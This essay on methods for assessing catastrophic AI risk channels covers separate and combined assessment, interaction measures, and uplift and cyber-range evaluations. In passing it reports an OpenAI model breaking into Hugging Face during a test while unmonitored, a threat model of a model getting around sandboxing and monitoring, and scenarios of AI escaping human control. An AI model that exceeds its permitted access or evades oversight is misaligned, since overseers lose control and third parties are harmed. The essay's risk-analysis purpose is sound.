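# Evaluating AI risk channels separately before assessing their interaction

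## What a risk channel is and what it means to assess one separately

People who assess the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence usually begin by dividing them into risk channels, which are routes from AI to serious harm. One team studies whether an AI model could help someone attack computer networks, another whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a third whether the model might act outside human control. A separate assessment estimates the risk in one channel without modelling what happens in the others. If a developer tests a new model separately for cyber misuse and biological misuse and gets acceptable results on both, it still has to decide whether the model is acceptable overall.

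The two results don't settle the matter on their own, because the answer also depends on whether the developer measured what the model can do or how likely harm is, and on whether either result accounts for the possibility that the other channel is active too.

### The basic terms

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, applies this definition of a hazard to advanced AI. Chin (2025) gives a biological example in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*: the hazard is a model with biological capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He counts the capability as a hazard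 because the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps medical researchers and may never hurt anyone.

A risk channel is the set of paths that lead from such hazards to one broad kind of harm, such as biological uplift. The boundaries between channels are partly a matter of choice. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) put bioterrorism and the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under one heading, malicious use. Someone who divides risks by type of harm would put bioterrorism under biology and the release of agents under loss of control. An effect that crosses two channels in one scheme can therefore fall within a single channel in another. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. They acknowledge that the risks are "not cleanly separable" but keep the categories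 because they help with explanation.

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through a channel, and how. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a novice with basic technical training uses a model to create a known biological threat. Chin prefers the term "risk model" because "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks, such as loss of control, have none.

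Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success that comes from using AI. Researchers measure it with an uplift study, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a comparison between people who have the AI system and a relevant baseline, such as people with internet access and no AI. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), most developers' safety rules require that the users in such a study be non-experts, that the help be enough to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and that the difference between the groups be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The measured uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and a model that looks much better than those tools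 may add little to what other AI systems already offer.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, in each category it tracks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thresholds can also be based on uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that regulators order a review whenever the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it passes a set value.

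A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one example, a monitoring system that checks every token (roughly, a word fragment) a model processes. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20% more computing.

### One channel from capability to harm

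*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of a misuse scenario into four quantities: how many actors attempt the attack, how many times each one tries per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt causes. Their product is the expected harm per year.

In cyber misuse, the capability is a model's ability to write working attack code. It leads to harm only if somebody wants to use it and has access to it. The developer can reduce the number of such actors by checking who its customers are. If a customer passes the check, the model may still refuse the request. If it doesn't refuse, monitoring may catch the account and cut the number of attempts. The victim's own defences can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and good backups may limit the damage if it does. Safeguards therefore act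 on all four quantities, and several of them are run by people other than the developer.

These quantities multiply, as an invented example shows. Without AI, 200 groups each make five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks a year. With AI, 300 groups each make eight attempts a year and 3% succeed, which gives 72. No single quantity rose by more than 60%, but the number of successful attacks is 3.6 times what it was. Measuring only the success rate would have shown a 50% increase.

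An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each of its steps, given that the earlier steps worked. Six steps at 80% each give about 26%, and raising each to 90% doubles the total to about 53%. But if one of the six stays at 5% whatever the AI does, the chance of the whole attack succeeding cannot exceed 5%, however much the AI helps with the other five. A capability result is therefore a poor substitute for a risk estimate, and it can overstate or understate the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one developer acknowledges this. The developer's threat scenarios describe an essential part of the path to catastrophe, and its tests cover that part, but much of the rest of the path lies outside the model.

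Even a single channel contains many such chains. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack for cyber alone, before pruning. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine scenarios, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given how much the numbers depend on expert judgement. The estimates also leave out some dependence within the channel. More groups would probably try an attack once it became more likely to work, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet measure this link.

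Separation is therefore relative, since an assessor who keeps cyber apart from biology still has to combine actors, steps and scenarios within cyber. The loss-of-control channel fits this scheme less well because there is no attacker to count and, as the same authors note, no AI-free baseline for measuring uplift.

### Four things that can be separate

When someone says that a developer assesses its risks separately, they could mean any of four activities.

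The first is testing capability. Biology and cyber tests cover different material, and different specialists write and mark them. This is the easiest of the four to keep separate, but a strict split can still hide risks. Murray and colleagues point out that one capability may pose too little risk to worry about until the assessor considers it alongside another.

The second is writing threat models. OpenAI writes one for each category, but the categories overlap. For example, its cyber threat model includes the possibility that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around the company's own sandboxing and monitoring, which would weaken its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

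The next step is to estimate risk, which means assigning a probability and a severity to harm. Developers' safety rules mostly skip this step. Murray and colleagues observe that the rules set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and not for risk itself. A developer can therefore have separate test results for every channel without having estimated the risk from any of them, alone or combined.

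The last is deciding on safeguards, where separation is hardest to maintain because many safeguards apply to more than one channel. Strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) keeps out thieves whether they want to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. OpenAI requires the same High security standard in all three of its tracked categories, and one internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence on every deployment the rules cover. More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company asks at each stage of development whether the "combined protections" are enough for what the model can do and reach.

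A developer can therefore carry out the first activity entirely separately for each channel and still carry out the last for the channels together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same mix in safeguard testing. Developers test each control individually to find weaknesses earlier and see where they lie, and test the controls together to see how they behave as a whole under realistic conditions.

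The joint decision can't repair a mistake made in an earlier activity. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. According to The Next Web, the company's chief scientist said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. An error in the first activity had left a safeguard in the fourth switched off. The following month OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the 2025 rules described here predate that revision.

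### Three policies

An organisation that has more than one channel to worry about can follow one of three policies.

A developer can assess each channel separately and stop there. In the opening example, the developer sees that both results are acceptable and releases the model. This decision assumes that the channels don't interact in any important way, though the developer may never have stated or even noticed that assumption.

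An organisation can follow a separate-first order, in which it completes the separate assessments and then uses them as the starting point for a combined one. Someone takes the two acceptable results and asks whether either would change if the other channel were active. Hendrycks and colleagues arranged their overview in roughly this way. They discussed their four sources of risk one at a time, over some 37 pages, then spent about a page on the connections between them just before the conclusion. The weakness of this policy is that the combined assessment comes last and so tends to be cut short. If it never happens, the organisation has followed the first policy while believing it followed the second.

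Assessors can instead evaluate channels together from the start. They begin with scenarios that may cross channels, such as a cyberattack that disables disease surveillance during an outbreak, and ask what they need to know about each channel to judge those scenarios. They may still run a biology test and a cyber test, but they use the scenarios to decide which tests to run and what each must measure.

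The second and third policies differ in the order of assessment, and an organisation can choose between them separately for each of the four activities. It might test capabilities separately first but write its threat models jointly from the start. The risk also depends on what the organisation does between the stages. A developer that waits for the combined assessment before releasing its model runs a different risk from one that releases it based on the separate results and does the combined assessment afterwards, though both could truthfully call their policy separate-first.

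### Isolated estimates and marginal probabilities

Whichever policy an organisation follows, somebody will eventually estimate the risk from one channel, such as "the probability of a biological catastrophe in the next ten years is 1%". That estimate can mean two things.

A separate estimate of risk from the biological channel may be an isolated estimate, which is the probability of harm through that channel assuming the other channels are inactive. It may also be a marginal probability, which is the probability of harm through that channel averaged over everything the other channels might do, with each possibility weighted by how likely it is. The two numbers are the same unless the channels influence one another.

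Suppose, using invented figures, that a major cyberattack has a 20% chance of occurring, and that the probability of a biological catastrophe is 1% without one and 5% with one, because an attack would slow the public health response. The isolated estimate is 1%. The marginal probability is 80% of 1% plus 20% of 5%, or 1.8%. Both figures correctly answer the question "how likely is a biological catastrophe?", so two honest experts could give different answers.

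A second analyst who uses the number in a combined assessment can misread it in two ways, and checking her arithmetic won't reveal either mistake. If she receives 1.8% and takes it for an isolated estimate, she counts the effect of cyberattacks twice and gets 3.24%. If she receives 1% and takes it for a marginal probability, she assumes the cyber effect is already included and doesn't add it, so her figure is a little over half of what it should be.

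The marginal probability also has to be updated whenever the risk from another channel changes. If better network defences halve the chance of a major cyberattack, the marginal probability of a biological catastrophe falls from 1.8% to 1.4%, even though nothing in biology has changed. The isolated estimate stays at 1%. The marginal probability is still the right figure for someone who wants to know how worried to be about biology today.

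In practice, people mix marginal and isolated estimates without meaning to. Murray and colleagues sensibly take their no-AI baselines largely from historical frequencies. Those frequencies were recorded while every other source of risk was operating as usual, so they are closer to marginal probabilities. An expert who then judges how much AI changes one step of one scenario will probably imagine everything else staying fixed, which gives something closer to an isolated estimate. Multiplying the baseline by the expert's estimate gives a number that is hard to classify as either kind.

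The word "marginal" adds to the confusion, because AI risk assessment already uses it in other ways. Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that AI adds to the baseline. OpenAI uses it as the heading for a rule that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Neither sense involves averaging over other channels. An assessor who asks an expert for a probability therefore does better to state the condition in full, either "assuming no major cyberattack" or "allowing for whatever else may happen", and to record which one the expert answered.

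## How two risk channels can interact

Suppose a major cyberattack would raise the chance of a biological catastrophe from 1% to 5%. An assessor needs to know why before deciding what to do about it. Backup systems for hospitals would help if the attack slows the public health response, but they would do much less if one leaked model is behind both events.

Two risk channels interact when the risk of both operating together differs from what a stated rule predicts from the risk of each alone. This can happen in at least five ways: one channel can supply a step the other needs, both can share a cause, harm in one can weaken the response to the other, one can speed up the other, or one can replace the other.

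### Five kinds of interaction

Many routes to harm include a step that an attacker can't complete alone. For example, a developer's safeguards may stop a group from getting a model's help with a biological weapon. If someone steals the model's weights in a cyberattack and passes them on, the group can run the model without those safeguards. The cyber channel has then supplied a step that the biological channel needed. Loss of control can also depend on cyber capability, since a model that can't get out of its test environment has few ways to act outside human control. Chin notes that a field called biocybersecurity has emerged to deal with cyber and biological risks together.

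The assessor has to ask what would have happened without the first channel, in this case the model theft. If the group could have completed the step anyway, the theft probably contributed nothing. When an equally capable model is free to download, the stolen one adds little, and the theft is a serious cyber incident with almost no effect on biological risk.

Two channels can also become more dangerous together because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose someone finds a way to make a widely used model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The same method would help people who want code for cyberattacks and people who want help with a pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis that gives no probabilities, distinguish common causes from propagation, in which one failure brings about the next.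 The distinction affects the remedy. In this example, catching every cyber attacker would not reduce the biological risk, but fixing the flaw in the model would reduce both risks. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide to epidemiological methods, describe a comparable medical case. A drug might work better for people with a certain hair colour because that colour is associated with a gene that affects the drug, so dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works.

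General progress in AI raises the risk in almost every channel, so as a common cause it is of doubtful use in explaining the link between any particular pair. If the cyber and biology teams both assume the same level of AI capability in their estimates, they have already accounted for this progress and may find no further link.

Harm in one channel can also weaken the response to harm in another. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki note that false information can make emergency messages unreliable and obstruct the response to a pandemic. They advise assessors to look at the effect on coordination, not just the quantity of AI-generated material. That seems right, because even a large number of fakes may do little damage if nobody believes them.

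The direction of this effect isn't always clear. A cyberattack a month before an outbreak might leave hospitals short of working equipment, or leave them with extra staff and a tested emergency plan. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that some interactions help institutions contain a disruption. An assessor who assumes that the response gets worse is assuming the direction of the interaction as well as its existence.

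Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, is the usual example of one channel speeding up another. Suppose that a dangerous biological capability is 24 months away and adequate safeguards are 18 months away, so the safeguards would arrive first. If automated research halves the time to the capability but the safeguards still take 18 months, the capability will exist without them for six months. This could sharply raise an estimate of the risk over the next 18 months, but it might hardly change a ten-year estimate, because the capability was coming anyway.

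This example may not hold if the same automation also speeds up work on safeguards. If it halves the time needed for that work too, the safeguards are ready after nine months, still three months before the capability. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control. The gap widens only if capability grows faster than control, and even then it may still leave enough margin.

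An attacker usually needs only one route, so one channel can replace another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if only the cyber route is open, 10% if only the biological route is open, and 12% if it can choose between them. Adding the separate figures gives 20%, which is 8 points too high. The separate figures also overstate the benefit of safeguards. A developer might expect to remove 10 points of risk by closing the biological route, but the group would turn to cyber and the risk would fall only from 12% to 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that blocking a pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also requires examining the alternatives.

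Attackers blocked from one channel are unlikely to switch to another if their skills or motives suit only the first. Network intruders who lose access to a model, for example, may give up rather than learn the biology needed for a biological attack. Blocking one channel doesn't shift accidents to another, because nobody is trying to cause them.

### Coincidence and double counting

Natural hazard researchers use a similar list. DRMKC, the European Commission's knowledge centre for disaster risk, presents five possible relations between hazards: independence, triggering (an earthquake sets off a landslide), changed conditions, compound hazards caused by the same larger event, and mutual exclusion. None of these matches replacement by an attacker, since reinforcing a city's buildings against earthquakes doesn't make a flood more likely.

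The list does include independence, where two hazards overlap in time and place but neither triggers the other or depends on it. Anticipation Hub's *Multi-hazard risk analysis methodologies* describes this as "pure coincidence". If a major cyberattack and a serious outbreak each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given decade, and neither affects the other, both will still occur in about 1% of decades, so seeing them together once is weak evidence of a link.

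Two events that overlap by coincidence can still make each other worse. They may require the same emergency staff, which would weaken the response and could make the total harm greater than the sum of what each would have caused alone. An assessor therefore has to ask separately whether one event makes the other more likely and whether it makes the other worse.

Double counting can look like an interaction when there isn't one. Hendrycks and colleagues separate malicious use, which includes the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents, from rogue AIs, meaning systems that escape human control. Suppose an assessor estimates a 3% risk from malicious use and 2% from loss of control, and both figures include the same 1% chance that a released agent causes a catastrophe. Adding the figures gives 5%, but if nothing else overlaps, the total is 4%. The one-point difference comes only from putting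 the same event under both headings, though it can look as if the two channels partly replace each other. It disappears once the assessor puts the event under one heading.

Real incidents can also be counted twice. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model carried out during a test, could go on a list of cyber incidents and on a list of incidents in which a model acted outside human control. If the two lists grew together, it would be partly because the same event was on both.

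### The additive measure and the ratio rule

To measure an interaction, an assessor needs four estimates of the risk of the same harm over the same period. They are the risk with neither channel active, with only A active, with only B active, and with both. The additive measure is:

I = R(both) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

The formula compares the combined increase from A and B with the sum of the increases that each causes alone. It adds R(neither) back because R(A) and R(B) each include it, so subtracting both removes it twice.

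Suppose the four risks are these:

| | B inactive | B active |
|---|---|---|
| A inactive | 1% | 3% |
| A active | 2% | 6% |

Channel A alone raises the risk from 1% to 2%, and channel B alone raises it from 1% to 3%, so the additive rule predicts 4% with both active. The actual figure is 6%, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 percentage points.

The ratio rule multiplies the baseline risk by each channel's factor. A doubles the baseline and B triples it, so the rule predicts 1% × 2 × 3 = 6%. The risk with both channels active is also 6%, so there is no interaction under this rule.

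Two analysts could take the same four numbers, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree about whether the channels interact, because they used different rules. Neither result means anything unless the analyst names the rule used.

In general, if A adds a points to a baseline of R and B adds b points, the additive rule predicts R + a + b and the ratio rule predicts R + a + b + ab/R. The predictions differ by ab/R, which is 1 × 2 / 1, or 2 points, in the example and is zero only if one of the channels has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact under at least one of the two rules. Stating only that "the risks interact" therefore conveys little more than that both channels affect the outcome.

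The additive rule fits two channels that each produce their own incidents without affecting the other's. The ratio rule fits channels that act on different steps of the same process. If A doubles the number of attempted attacks and B triples each attempt's chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises sixfold. The ratio rule fails when each channel supplies a step the other needs. The risk might then be zero with neither channel, zero with either alone, and 5% with both. The additive rule gives an interaction of 5 percentage points, but the ratio rule would require dividing by zero.

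Assessors don't need a rule for choosing between differences and ratios in one case, which is when a measure helps in one situation and does harm in another. VanderWeele and Knol call this a "qualitative interaction", and assessors can report it without choosing because the effect changes direction on both scales. For example, disconnecting hospital networks might reduce the harm from a cyberattack but increase it if an outbreak is also under way, because doctors could no longer report cases electronically.

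### Which rule suits a decision about expected harm

The additive measure is the right one for decisions about expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size, so each percentage point of probability adds the same expected harm, whatever its source. If the catastrophe in the example would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths with both channels active is 60,000. An assessor who adds the separate effects gets 40,000 and misses the 20,000 due to the 2-point interaction. Readers will make this mistake if they see "no interaction" reported in an analysis based on ratios and then add the separate increases.

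The additive measure also shows where a safeguard would prevent the most harm. Shutting down channel B lowers the risk from 3% to 1% where channel A is inactive, and from 6% to 2% where A is active. Both cut the risk by two thirds, but the second prevents twice as much harm. Ratios can even mislead. If the risk with both channels active were 5.5%, B would multiply the risk by 3 without A and by only 2.75 with A. A developer who relied on these ratios might use the safeguard where A is inactive, although it would remove only 2 percentage points of risk there, compared with 3.5 where A is active.

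In lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol take from an earlier study, the risk for non-smokers was 0.11% without asbestos exposure and 0.67% with it. For smokers, the risk was 0.95% without exposure and 4.5% with it. Asbestos multiplied the risk by about six among non-smokers and by less than five among smokers. Yet if these differences are causal, removing the asbestos would prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 exposed smokers and about 6 per 1,000 exposed non-smokers.

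The evidence on how the two hazards combine is inconsistent. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a very large study of American insulation workers, published in 1979, in which smoking raised the risk about tenfold, asbestos about fivefold, and the two together about fiftyfold. This is almost exactly what the ratio rule predicts. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pooled results from 17 studies. In its cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, smoking multiplied the risk by 6.4, asbestos by 2.7, and both together by 8.9. That is about half of what the ratio rule predicts and only a little more than the additive rule predicts. These researchers could count cancers among people exposed to both hazards, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so AI assessors can't expect data to settle which rule better predicts the joint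 risk.

Ratios may still be better for prediction. Comparisons of many medical studies have found that ratios vary less between studies than differences do, so a ratio measured in one population may apply to another better than a difference would. VanderWeele and Knol caution that this pattern may partly reflect differences in statistical power. If the pattern is real and also holds for AI, an assessor could reasonably use the ratio rule to predict a joint risk and the additive measure to decide how to respond.

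Epidemiologists have often reported ratios because their software does so by default. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading journals. Most of the studies looked for interactions, but only one reported an additive measure. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) find that recent work favours the additive scale, partly because of its importance for public health. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and ratio measures and, where possible, the underlying risks. For AI, this would mean publishing all four estimates so that readers could apply either rule.

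Addition is also safe when the figures already include the effects of the other channels. Sienicki and Sienicki show that the expected losses from several channels add up to the expected total even when the channels depend on one another, provided nobody counts a loss twice. Each loss has to come from an assessment of the channels operating together rather than in isolation. A common cause can therefore leave the total expected harm unchanged while making two disasters much more likely to happen at once. The expected total doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a government planning hospital capacity.

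### How Hendrycks and colleagues connect four sources of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe three scenarios that link these sources.

In the scenario that leads to malicious use, companies are racing to develop AI. One of them saves money on information security, and its model leaks. The leak makes it more likely that someone with harmful intentions gets the access they need to misuse the model.

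Another scenario combines an intense race with a poor safety culture. A research team mistakes general improvements in capability for progress on safety. This mistake speeds up development and leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting systems. Faster development also adds to the competitive pressure, creating a feedback loop. The scenario ends with the release of a powerful system that escapes human control.

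In the remaining scenario, competition between armed forces leads to more powerful and more autonomous AI weapons, which would make a loss of control deadlier. The closest of the five kinds is the supply of a step, because the weapons provide the means to do harm on a large scale. But the scenario mainly changes the severity of a loss of control, so an assessor who applied the additive measure only to its probability could miss the connection. The assessor would need to apply the measure to expected harm to find it.

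Elsewhere in their overview, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that severe malicious use could destabilise society and so make other risks more likely. They don't explain how, but the most natural reading is that an unstable society would find it harder to contain a second emergency.

All three scenarios begin with a race. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four categories as causes of risk and call the AI race an environmental or structural cause. In the terms used here, the race is less a channel than a condition that raises the risk in several channels at once. It makes malicious use more likely through the leak and loss of control more likely through haste. Chin's example also starts with an AI race, which creates geopolitical risks; an authoritarian regime then uses AI to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

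When an attacker can choose between routes, the combined risk can be well below the sum of the separate estimates. None of the scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues describe involves this kind of replacement. Every connection they describe increases the risk, so a reader who relied on their scenarios alone would expect the combined risk always to exceed the sum.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that targeted work, such as technical research on controlling AI, is not enough and that broad interventions are needed too. Easing the competitive pressure of the race would lower the risk in more than one channel, which supports their conclusion. But the scenarios are imagined and come without probabilities, so they can't show how large the interactions are or how far off a set of separate estimates would be. AISES's *Discussion of Connections Between Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on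 AI safety, says more strongly that it "would be a mistake to address each AI risk in isolation". That is a good reason not to stop at separate assessments, but it leaves open whether an assessor should begin with them.

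## Reasons to assess channels separately first

Five premises support assessing channels separately first. Biology and cyber tests need different experts and equipment. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of channels. A combined model needs single-channel estimates as inputs. Other people can check a result about one channel and attach a safeguard to it. If channels affect each other only weakly, assessors lose little by studying them separately. All five premises are at least partly true, but some support separate testing and have little bearing on which assessment should come first.

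### Different experts and instruments

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled one way of producing a virus. About half could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. The main measure was the share who finished the three core tasks, which was four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

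This doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

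The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' cyber capability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives April 2026 results for an Anthropic model, which completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

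| | Wet-lab trial | 32-step cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Beginners | An AI model acting alone |
| Comparison | Beginners without AI | Other AI models |
| What the testers count | People who finish three core tasks | Steps completed, and attempts that reach the end |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 in May |
| What the test leaves out | Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory | Getting into the network, and active defenders |

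The cyber result is a percentage of attempts by a machine (three in ten, or 30%), while the biological result is a percentage of people. Neither is a probability of harm, so the two figures don't show that the cyber risk is about six times the biological risk.

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that separate assessments should come first. Two teams of specialists can work under a joint plan, and without one they may produce results that nobody can combine. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues had a comparison group, so they could estimate a ratio that an assessor can apply to the risk without AI, but AISI's range has no such group and so can't provide a comparable ratio.

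One reply is that specialists can convert their own results into a common unit, such as the expected harm per year that Murray and colleagues use, and that this takes detailed knowledge of the channel. That is a good reason to leave this to them, but the conversion only works if the teams agree on the unit before they design their tests.

The tests also run at very different speeds, which is a better argument for separation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, a newer and harder range. A laboratory trial of the same model would take months. A developer that waited for both results would delay an urgent cyber finding, and one that used the existing laboratory trial would combine results for models released more than a year apart.

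### The number of combinations

Each channel can be in a set or out of it, so n channels form 2^n possible sets. Excluding the empty set and the n sets with a single channel leaves 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more channels. Four channels have 11 combinations: six pairs, four sets of three, and one set of all four. Eight channels have 247. Going from four channels to eight therefore doubles the number of separate assessments but multiplies the number of combinations by more than 22.

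Each combination of channels can also contain many scenarios. The cyber study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine scenarios in one channel. Two channels with nine each would have 81 pairs of scenarios.

Measuring an interaction by experiment also takes more participants. To test whether AI helps people more when they also have something that another channel would supply, researchers would need four groups: people with neither form of help, people with only AI, people with only the other help, and people with both. If the groups are the same size and their results vary equally, the estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of AI's average effect, so reaching the same precision would take four times as many people. The wet-lab trial would need about 600 people, and its 153 were already too few to settle the simpler question.

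Assessors can probably discard most of the 247 combinations quickly, however. One way is to use each channel's marginal probability of causing harm, since a combination can't be more likely than its least likely channel. Suppose an assessor ignores any combination with less than a 0.5% chance of occurring. If one of the eight channels has a marginal probability of 0.1%, she can drop all 127 combinations that include it.

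Doing the separate assessments first would supply numbers for the screening, but these are often isolated estimates, and the rule doesn't hold for those. When each channel supplies a step the other needs, both isolated estimates can be zero even if the joint risk is large, so an assessor who screened by them would discard the combination that mattered most. The rule also covers only cases in which both channels cause the kind of harm the assessor is counting. The theft of a model, for example, could lead to a biological catastrophe without being a catastrophe itself.

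Screening by mechanism is safer. For each pair of channels, the assessor asks one question about each of the five kinds of interaction, such as whether one channel could supply a step the other needs or whether the two share a cause. Four channels require 30 questions and eight require 140, or somewhat more if she asks about each direction separately. A small group could probably answer them in a few days, before anyone has finished a laboratory trial. The group could still miss a combination that becomes dangerous only when three channels are active, because no pair would look suspicious.

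There are too many combinations of channels to study all of them in depth, but assessors shouldn't ignore them until the separate assessments are finished, because drawing up a short list of plausible pairs takes little work.

### Inputs for a combined model

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that AI companies could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of them, cross-impact analysis, deals with interactions. Assessors break an issue down into events, ask experts how likely the events are and how they are correlated, and use the answers to identify likely combinations. To estimate how likely two events are to happen together, an assessor needs to know how likely each one is, as well as how they are correlated.

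These inputs don't have to be isolated estimates. In the earlier cyberattack example, an analyst could build a combined model from the 20% chance of an attack and the probability of a biological catastrophe without an attack (1%, the isolated estimate) and with one (5%). She could also build it from the 20% chance of an attack, the marginal probability of a catastrophe (1.8%), and the probability of both (20% of 5%, or 1%). If the events were independent, the probability of both would be only 0.36%. Each set of three numbers can be calculated from the other, so she can use either, as long as she knows which set she has.

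Specialists can give isolated estimates more easily than marginal ones. A biologist who assumes that no major cyberattack occurs can stay within her own field, but to give a marginal probability she needs a view on how likely a cyberattack is.

The choice often hardly affects the result. The gap between the two estimates is the probability of a cyberattack multiplied by the amount it adds to the biological risk. In the example, that is 20% of 4 percentage points, or 0.8 points. If the chance of a cyberattack were only 1%, the gap would be 0.04 points, which is probably much smaller than the biologist's own uncertainty.

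The gap matters most when the other channel is likely to be active, as cyber misuse is. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. An isolated estimate of biological risk that assumed no AI-assisted cyberattacks would rest on an outdated assumption.

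A more serious problem with this premise is that an analyst who combines channels may not need the total risk from each one. To assess the danger of a stolen model, for example, she needs the probability that a group succeeds when it uses the model without safeguards. A biology team that tested the model with its safeguards on would give her the wrong number, even if it tested carefully.

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to what she needs. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, which filter for dangerous requests, so their result also bears on what beginners could do with a stolen model of that generation. AISI also turned off the safeguards for its Zero Energy tests. Separate tests can therefore produce the right inputs for a combined model if the testers choose the right conditions. To choose them deliberately, someone has to sketch the combined scenarios before testing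 starts. That is much less work than a full combined assessment, but a strict separate-first order does not allow it.

### Checking results and choosing safeguards

When researchers publish a result about one channel, others can find out whether it is right and why. In the wet-lab trial, for example, one task included a step that participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the task asked for the right ones, yet only 12 of them completed the task. This suggested that most of the others lacked practical skill.

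Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 41% of them did, compared with 21% of the original 56. The AI models had often given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

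The trial's main result is still 5.2% against 6.6%, but it is now much weaker evidence about newer models, because part of the obstacle was bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues could discover this because the trial kept detailed records of one kind of work. If the original researchers had published only an overall probability of AI catastrophe, nobody could have traced an error in it to a laboratory notebook.

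Readers can scrutinize AISI's cyber results in the same way. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the set-up of Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Readers who know this can treat the result with more caution, but they couldn't do so if AISI had already merged it into a combined estimate.

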